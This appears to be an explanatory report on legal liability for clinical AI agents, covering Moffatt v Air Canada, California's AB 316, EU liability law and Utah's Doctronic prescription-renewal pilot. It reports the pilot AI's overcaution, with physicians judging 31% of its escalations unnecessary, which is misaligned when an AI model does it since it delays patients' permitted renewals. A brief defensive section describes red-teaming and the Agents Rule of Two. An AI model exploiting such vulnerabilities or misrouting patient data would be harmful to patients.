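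In product liability, one wrong output does not prove a bad design. Suppose an agent sends one message in 10,000 to the wrong person, while nurses doing the same job missend three in 10,000. The agent could be safer than the nurses it replaced and still have injured a patient. The developer may also have updated the model since the injury, so the patient's experts need the version that was in use at the time. In the United States, where product liability is mostly state law, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

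Patients rarely have a contract with the developer. Hospitals do, but developers seldom promise that every output will be correct, so a hospital may have to prove that the agent performed worse overall than the contract required.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

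The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

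Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarised this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and rejected it. The phrase was Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had not explained, though news reports later attributed the phrase to the airline.

The case is a useful sign of how judges may react when a company blames its software, but it is weak authority. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how carefully anyone had tested it. A hospital with good test records could make a stronger argument that it took reasonable care. The airline's chatbot also only gave information. When an agent changes a prescription, the patient may not have relied on any statement, and would probably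 need to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### California's AB 316

California has since barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

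The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Patients must still prove every part of their claim, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make this easier.

The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would use the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. A hospital could therefore argue that the patient would have fallen ill anyway, or that the developer was mostly to blame.

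Courts will have to decide when a permitted argument about foreseeability becomes the forbidden argument that the AI acted on its own. The two are close when a hospital argues that nobody could have foreseen an error because the model is unpredictable. A court could reasonably respond that a hospital knowingly using an unpredictable system should foresee some errors and guard against them.

### The EU's product liability directive

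European patients will soon be able to claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products and defines software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December". The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

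A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and the likely effects of other products connected to it. A patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive eases each step:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
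2. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the patient shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
3. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
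5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Developers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software or updates under their control, or from a missing safety update. For example, if the developer of the potassium agent supplied the results tool and its overnight update, it could not avoid liability by showing that the tool worked properly when sold. It could still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though a simple test could have revealed that the tool returned the oldest result first.

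The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. It does not cover distress about a privacy breach that causes none of these harms. It mostly does not apply to hospitals and clinicians, because they use products rather than manufacture them. Patients who claim that a hospital was careless must normally rely on national negligence or contract law.

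### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use AI, and breaches can lead to fines. The Act does not create a compensation scheme for patients, but a breach can help a patient who sues, because failure to meet a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption of a defect.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, design the system for logging and human oversight, and assess it before sale. The duties of the deployer, such as a hospital, appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The hospital must:

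- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign competent people to oversee the system;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk even when used as instructed;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first and then to others, including the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

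| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety laws, including medical devices, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes | 2 August 2028 |
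| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before the new duties began | 2 August 2030 |

An agent that helps manage potassium could well be a medical device, in which case the August 2028 date would apply. If the agent was on the market by then, a private hospital would have these duties only after a significant change to the agent's design. The European Commission can also remove duties that medical device law already covers.

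A hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it makes a "substantial modification" to that system, or if it gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but must usually share documentation, known failure modes and technical access with the hospital. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It is unclear whether widening an agent's permissions counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on that concept, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

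### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A court may order one party to pay the patient while a contract makes another bear the cost. Developers use several kinds of term:

- A **disclaimer** limits what they promise, for example by stating that a clinician must review every output.
- A **liability cap** sets the most they will pay, often based on the customer's yearly fee.
- An **indemnity** is a promise to reimburse the other side for certain losses, usually with conditions.

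Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient $500,000, and the developer's contract caps its liability at one year's fee of $80,000. Even if the agent's error caused the harm, the hospital or its insurer must pay the remaining $420,000. A full indemnity would be better for the hospital, but it might apply only if the hospital had followed the developer's instructions, and a start-up with no money could not pay it.

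These terms bind the companies that signed them. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The manufacturer can, however, agree not to recover money from a small company that supplied a faulty software component, which could help a start-up sell a tool to a large developer. In California, a disclaimer in the hospital's contract does not stop a patient from suing the developer, although it may influence how a court views the product's warnings.

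A company that relies on a contract in its defence must be able to produce it. Air Canada cited its tariff's terms against Moffatt but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and the defence failed.

Insurance also affects who pays. Malpractice policies typically cover clinicians' professional services. If an agent acts without a clinician's approval, the insurer may dispute whether anyone provided such a service. Cyber insurance may cover a privacy breach but exclude physical injury, and the developer's own policy may exclude medical advice. If an agent sends a private test result to a stranger and the right patient goes untreated, the harm might not be covered by any of the three. Insurers can cover AI systems, and Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, has malpractice insurance for its system. Before connecting an agent, a hospital should get written confirmation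 of whether its policy covers actions that no clinician approved and whether it must tell the insurer when it changes the agent's permissions.

### Compensation, discipline and blame

Compensation is meant to repair a loss, so the law often requires an organisation with money or insurance to pay it, even if that organisation did nothing wrong. Professional discipline depends on whether somebody is fit to practise, and moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done.

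Suppose Dr Osei, the potassium clinic's physician, has too little time for her reviews and approves a dangerous dose change that injures a patient. The clinic's insurer may pay the patient, while the licensing board investigates only her. Most of the moral blame may belong to a manager who ignored her complaints about the workload, but who needs no licence and pays no compensation. If an undetectable software fault caused the injury instead, a company might owe compensation under strict liability even though nobody deserves blame.

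In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), health care lawyer James Hennessy thinks there is too little case law to predict how American courts will divide liability for agents. Meanwhile, physicians still answer to state licensing boards, which he expects to face the question too. A physician should therefore not assume that the developer's promise to pay for injuries also protects her licence.

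### A worked claim

Suppose a hospital buys the potassium agent in January 2027, soon after it first goes on sale. The developer's instructions require a policy gate that compares the patient number in every call with the one set by the scheduler. In March, to clear a backlog, the hospital's IT department removes that check and lets the agent message any patient.

The agent then finds a potassium of 6.6 for Ruth Keller but sends the result, and advice to come in at once, to Ruth Kellner. Kellner sees the wrong name and deletes the message. Nobody warns Keller, who collapses two days later with an abnormal heart rhythm and spends a week in hospital.

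The records would answer different parts of her claim:

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's task | The task was for Keller | Why the message went elsewhere |
| Tool results and tool calls | Whether a search returned Kellner's number or the model chose it wrongly | Whether a better model would have avoided the error |
| Policy history | Who removed the check, when, and who approved it | Whether they understood the risk |
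| Developer's instructions | The hospital had a warning | Whether the product made it too easy to ignore |
| Message receipts | Kellner opened the message and Keller received none | Whether Keller would have come in |
| Laboratory and medical records | How high her potassium was, and when | Whether earlier treatment would have prevented the collapse |

The last two rows concern causation, which may be the hardest part. If Keller usually opened the hospital's messages within an hour and lived nearby, she probably would have come in. A physician would have to testify that treatment that day would probably have protected her heart.

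The hospital should also be able to show who was supervising the agent. Good evidence would include a named reviewer with authority to intervene, a defined trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the agent behaved abnormally. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that an organisational chart is not enough. Under the EU directive, Keller has three years to start proceedings from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could destroy the best evidence for either side, so it should preserve them as soon as it learns of an incident.

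The likely results in California and the EU differ most for the developer:

| Issue | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Was the hospital negligent? | Strong claim, because it removed a safety check against instructions | Probably strong too, but national law decides |
| Can a defendant blame the agent's autonomy? | No, because AB 316 bars it | This would not excuse a manufacturer, whose liability does not depend on fault |
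| Is the agent a product? | Not settled for software of this kind | Yes |
| Does the hospital's mistake reduce what the developer owes Keller? | It may, because courts can compare fault | No, if a defect in the agent also caused the injury |
| Can she claim for the privacy breach? | Yes, state medical privacy law allows $1,000 for a negligent release even without proof of loss | Yes, under data protection law, if she proves harm such as distress |

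The developer's best argument is that the agent was safe until the hospital removed the check. This is persuasive if an engineer had to rewrite the policy to remove it, but weaker if anyone in the IT department could turn it off by unticking a box, because the developer should then have foreseen that a busy hospital might do so.

In Europe, Keller's lawyers might also argue that the hospital had become a manufacturer. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or changes the danger. Removing the check increased the danger, but the developer had warned against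 this very change, so the hospital could argue that the risk assessment had foreseen it.

The hospital could also argue that it never put the agent "into service", which the directive defines as the first commercial use of a product that was not already on the market. Courts may well reject such a literal reading, but this is uncertain. Keller would be wise to make ordinary negligence her main claim against the hospital.

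The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would add little to a claim from March 2027 because they would not yet apply. Once they apply, a hospital that ignored the instructions for a high-risk agent would breach a specific legal duty as well as take a foolish risk.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. The EU's directive imposes strict liability, although patients must still show a defect and developers keep some defences.

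One argument for strict liability is that developers can inspect their models and judge whether they tested them well, while patients cannot. Another is that a developer can spread the cost of injuries through its prices and insurance, when a single patient may be unable to bear it.

Defenders of negligence liability reply that it rewards good behaviour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that companies invest in testing, safety measures and monitoring because they may have to pay for negligence. If developers had to pay for every injury, however careful they had been, the threat might keep useful agents off the market, especially those from small companies. In medicine, many patients get worse whatever anyone does, so a rule that made developers pay for every bad outcome would also make them pay for harm caused by disease.

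Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of harm a year, and a better patient check would cost $10,000 and prevent $60,000 of it. A developer that expects to pay for its mistakes should buy the check under either negligence or strict liability. Patients then bear the remaining $40,000 under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer bears it and so still has a reason to look for improvements that no court would have known to demand. Strict liability therefore has the greatest advantage when outsiders cannot tell which precautions were available, which is common with AI models.

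For clinical agents, it seems sensible to use both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability for defects suits developers, and also hospitals that rebuild an agent's safeguards, because they control the design. Negligence suits physicians and nurses, who should answer for careless decisions but cannot insure against every fault in software that somebody else chose. Victims could also be compensated before fault is decided, as with Britain's self-driving cars, where the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

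## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

People with long-term illnesses regularly need a clinician's authorisation to keep taking the same drug. In Utah, an AI system made by the New York company Doctronic handles some of these renewals under a contract with the state. The contract sets out what the system may do, how physicians check its decisions and who can be held accountable for mistakes. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the Office") and its Division of Professional Licensing ("the Division") signed it with Doctronic on 23 and 24 October 2025. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a news release of 6 January, made it public.

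Utah law normally limits prescribing to licensed professionals. Under the state's "regulatory sandbox", officials can temporarily set a rule aside for one company to learn whether the rule should change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract, and all three parties signed it, although its title calls it a draft. Schedule A lists the rules the Division will not enforce. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, whose safeguards the company must follow, and Schedule C lists the drugs.

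### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Schedule C has 192 entries, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and heart drugs.

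This is a good example of least privilege, because a system that can only repeat an existing prescription cannot start a new treatment or increase a dose. An unchanged renewal can still be dangerous if the patient's health has changed. Lisinopril and spironolactone, both on the list, can raise potassium, so renewing them could harm a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated.

The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) described the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and several statins, because the memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins. The memo also proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office has since removed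 flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

### How a request reaches the pharmacy

Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril. Schedule B and the agreement's disclosure rules give this sequence:

1. The patient asks for a renewal. Before discussing the drug, Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state.
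2. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity service checks who they are.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose, and compares the name with the verified identity.
4. The system searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
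5. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and blood tests.
6. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
7. The pharmacy receives an approved renewal with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

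In the first phase, a physician must also approve the renewal before step 7. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

Most of step 5 depends on what the patient tells the AI, so a patient who does not know that their kidney function has fallen can answer every question truthfully and still get the wrong renewal. The identity service and the pharmacy record are useful because they do not rely on the patient's answers.

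The sequence also has a weak fallback. If the software cannot match the patient's name or read the label, it tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support, which is little use to someone with two tablets left. Doctronic could tell patients that Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency supply of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

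Schedule B has no step for informing the clinician who originally prescribed the drug. That clinician may have been planning to order a blood test when the patient called for a renewal.

### The three review phases

Physicians check less as the pilot progresses:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every AI decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
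| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

The table follows the signed agreement, but the Office has since changed the threshold for leaving phase one. Its FAQ describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, although Schedule B counts patients. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is a clear improvement, because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about blood thinners. For phase two, Schedule B requires physicians to review every decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

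Doctronic cannot move to phase two without the Office's approval. Schedule B lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark, such as a minimum rate of agreement with physicians, so the Office has a lot of discretion over what counts as good enough.

Phase two is a bigger step than it may look in the table, because a patient could collect 90 days of tablets before a physician reviews the case. Schedule B sets no deadline for that review and no procedure for recalling a bad renewal. To recall one, Doctronic would need to cancel the prescription at the pharmacy, reach the patient and confirm that they had stopped taking the drug.

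In phase three, a rare fault could go undetected for months. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample about 41%. The company also plans to have another AI model review every conversation, which would help unless that model missed the same problems.

Around August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October. According to its FAQ, the Office must decide on any continuation, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

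### Results from the first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. Converted to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
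|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The actual number of cases was probably much lower. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither outlet gives its size, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and agreed with 91%, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would narrow to about 89–93%.

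The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the first or second physician approved 97%. The 97% figure overstates agreement because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could add an approval but not reverse one. If two physicians independently reviewed every case and each approved 91%, at least one would approve about 99%, but both would approve only about 83%.

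Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The Office wrote that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome". Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a delay, but the system could then approve renewals that needed a physician. If tuning turned 10% of the 193 justified escalations in the table above into renewals, it would add about 19 doubtful renewals to the 22 that neither physician approved.

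### Why agreement is not a measure of patients' health

Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures, so they had an interest in the result. A more basic problem is that they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the patient on lisinopril had a potassium of 5.8 at another clinic last week and has not been told. Neither the AI nor the reviewing physician would have that result, so both would approve the renewal and the pilot would record an agreement.

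Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. A physician who asks for another blood test may be more careful than the AI or may be asking for something the patient does not need. For this reason, the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for public reports that compare AI–physician disagreement with disagreement between physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is more useful than the 91% figure alone, though physicians working from the same incomplete history can all agree and still be wrong.

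The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a similar objection in a letter to Utah's medical board. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed tests of whether the system misses significant problems, causes medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients. The College also warned of automation bias among clinicians.

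Doctronic's earlier evidence came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a study of 500 consultations, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results persuaded the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while the danger in a renewal is often a slow change that the patient has not noticed.

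After about three months, the Office had heard of no serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It reported that cases of disagreement carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If none of the first 1,250 did, the rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 serious injuries per 100,000 patients. These limits assume that somebody would notice and report every injury. A patient who collapsed might never connect the collapse with a renewal months earlier, and Doctronic has to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of.

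The possible benefits are equally uncertain. The Office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford their drugs, and faster renewals do not lower drug prices. The Office acknowledges that it lacks robust evidence of benefit because it scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

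To measure patients' health, the state would need to follow them after renewal. It could compare their missed doses, blood pressure and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. But people who choose an AI service may differ from those who do not, as the memo points out. The Office has begun an independent review, and its slides mention outside validation of the data Doctronic reported. Validation could confirm that physicians agreed in 91% of cases, but it would not show what happened to the patients.

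### Should the AI need the full medical record?

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record may also include test results, new diagnoses, past reactions and a note explaining why a physician stopped a drug. The Office's memo weighed three ways to deal with this gap:

- **A hard requirement.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or after a free video appointment.
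- **Encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend one of those options on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient refused both.
- **No change.** Doctronic would continue to rely on pharmacy records and the patient's answers.

The Office recommended encouragement rather than a requirement. It argued that ordinary care often falls short of a full review too, since busy clinics renew drugs from a queue and telehealth services treat patients whose records they have never seen. A requirement could also make access harder for people without a regular clinician, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

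Other services' poor access to records is a weak defence of the pilot, as the memo partly concedes, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. The memo also recognises that old information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need. If the pilot had strictly required a record, patients without one could still have used the free appointment, although this would have added a delay.

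The memo's rules for individual drugs are more convincing than its general recommendation. Adjusting the strictness to the drug seems better than applying one rule to 190 drugs. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, certain neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures. A yes to any of these would send the patient to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, the memo proposed a blood panel within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and electrolytes such as potassium.

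### Attempts to manipulate the system

An outside team also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave as a user might. On its pilot page, the Office reports only that the team found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

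The system needs firm limits outside the model because it has all three powers that the Agents Rule of Two warns against combining. It reads untrusted material such as patients' messages and photographs, has access to private drug histories, and in later phases can send a prescription without a person's approval. Ordinary software can compare the drug with Schedule C and the dose with the pharmacy record, so that nothing written in a chat can change either.

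Those checks would not catch a patient who lies about side effects to keep a drug. Such a patient may be quite typical, and is not a hacker. A physician on a video call could also be deceived, but might notice that the patient was confused or out of breath.

### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal?

The agreement treats professional discipline and compensation differently. Under Schedule A, the Division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews prescriptions within the agreement's terms. It also will not discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct solely because they are the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as they did not deal directly with the patient or another provider.

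According to the Office's FAQ, every prescription still goes out under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record, and physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". This is true only in the narrow sense that the standards still exist, because the Division has promised not to enforce some of them against physicians who merely lend their names. That promise is fair to physicians, since in phase three more than 90% of the renewals in a physician's name may go out without the physician ever seeing them. It also means that a patient can learn little from the name on the prescription about who made the decision.

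The agreement states twice that injured patients keep their legal remedies. They can sue Doctronic, and nothing in the agreement prevents a claim against the named physician. Doctronic must also indemnify the Office and the Division against claims over renewals, which protects the state but gives patients no extra money.

In its public terms of service, however, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the Office's memo. Doctronic could have argued that a patient with $50,000 in hospital bills had agreed to accept $200. A court might have rejected that argument, but the patient would have had to pay a lawyer to contest it.

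The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the other two terms to claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was taking part in clinical judgement and should accept the liability that comes with it. The Office now tells patients in its FAQ that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The state should have caught the terms before the launch, since they were public and undercut a central promise of the agreement.

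Insurance rules have also become clearer. The original agreement required Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but did not mention malpractice cover. The FAQ requires companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, or to self-insure by paying claims from their own funds, which protects patients only if the company has enough money. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out liability for such systems, mostly because nobody has brought these cases to them.

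The agreement is weaker on records, which could decide a claim. Schedule B requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the log available for review. But Schedule A exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. An injured patient might therefore have to go to court to see the questions the AI asked. The state could fix this by requiring Doctronic to give every patient a copy of the conversation and the reasons for the decision.

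### The medical board's call for suspension

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing prescriptions without that assessment could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

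The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported monthly, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot. It also complained that the board members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

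The state had the better argument for phase one, provided that physicians had enough time and information to review each case properly. Its reply was weaker on the later phases, because the board objected to renewals without a clinician's assessment and the pilot is meant to make most renewals happen that way. Success in phase one cannot fully answer that objection, since a physician was there to correct the AI's mistakes.

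The board was also right about the process. Its chair, Alan Smith, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that officials had in effect told the board it had no say. The same report describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The board's complaints seem to have had some effect. The Office now meets regularly with a working group from the board, which sees new clinical proposals before approval. The memo's rules for higher-risk drugs were also a response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards.

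Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension. The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, but did not call for an immediate halt.

Federal law may also apply, and Utah cannot waive it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system qualifies. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

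### Legion Health, Nolla Health and ADVOCATE

Utah has since approved a second renewal service, from Legion Health, with a narrower scope. The Utah Department of Commerce says it serves stable patients who already take non-controlled psychiatric drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. Like Doctronic's system, it cannot diagnose, start a drug or adjust a dose, and it passes doubtful cases to a clinician. A short list of similar drugs makes it easier to write good questions and to find physicians with the right expertise. Renewals can still be unsafe, because patients whose condition is getting worse may not describe their mood reliably.

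A newer agreement sets firmer conditions for reducing human review. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatment. Two physicians approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. Before reducing this review, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

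Doctronic's agreement rate was 91% with the first physician reviewers and 97% when agreement with either reviewer counted. It would fail a 95% threshold on the first measure but pass on the second. A threshold therefore needs an exact definition of agreement, set before anyone sees the results. The right threshold also depends on the drug, since a mistake with acne cream is usually much less serious than a mistake with a blood thinner.

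The federal health research agency ARPA-H has launched a broader programme, ADVOCATE, to build AI agents that help manage cardiovascular disease. Managing the disease often means changing a drug or dose as the patient's condition changes. If ADVOCATE's agents make those changes, their developers cannot rely on the simplest safeguard in Utah's renewal pilots, which is that the AI may only repeat what a clinician has already prescribed.

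## How driverless vehicles handle limits, failure and responsibility

Makers of driverless cars limit the conditions in which the cars drive and plan what the cars will do when those conditions end. They do this because traffic is different on every trip, so the cars cannot repeat an earlier decision the way Utah's renewal services do. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested this approach over more than 270 million driverless miles, far more use than any clinical agent has had.

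### Operational design domains, safe stops and SAE levels

J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. An **operational design domain** is the set of conditions that engineers designed a system to drive in, such as certain roads, places, speeds and weather. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets in rain but exclude snow and unpaved roads.

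A permission limits what a system may do, while a domain describes the conditions in which it should work properly. The potassium agent could act within its permissions but outside its domain, for example by following up a patient on dialysis when its rules assume working kidneys.

A **minimal risk condition** is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The right place to stop depends on the road. A car with a failed sensor might pull up at the kerb on a quiet street, but on a freeway it should usually try to reach the shoulder or an exit, because stopping in a lane of moving traffic is dangerous.

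SAE's levels describe who does the driving and who must respond when the system reaches a limit:

| Level | What the system does | Who responds at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver |
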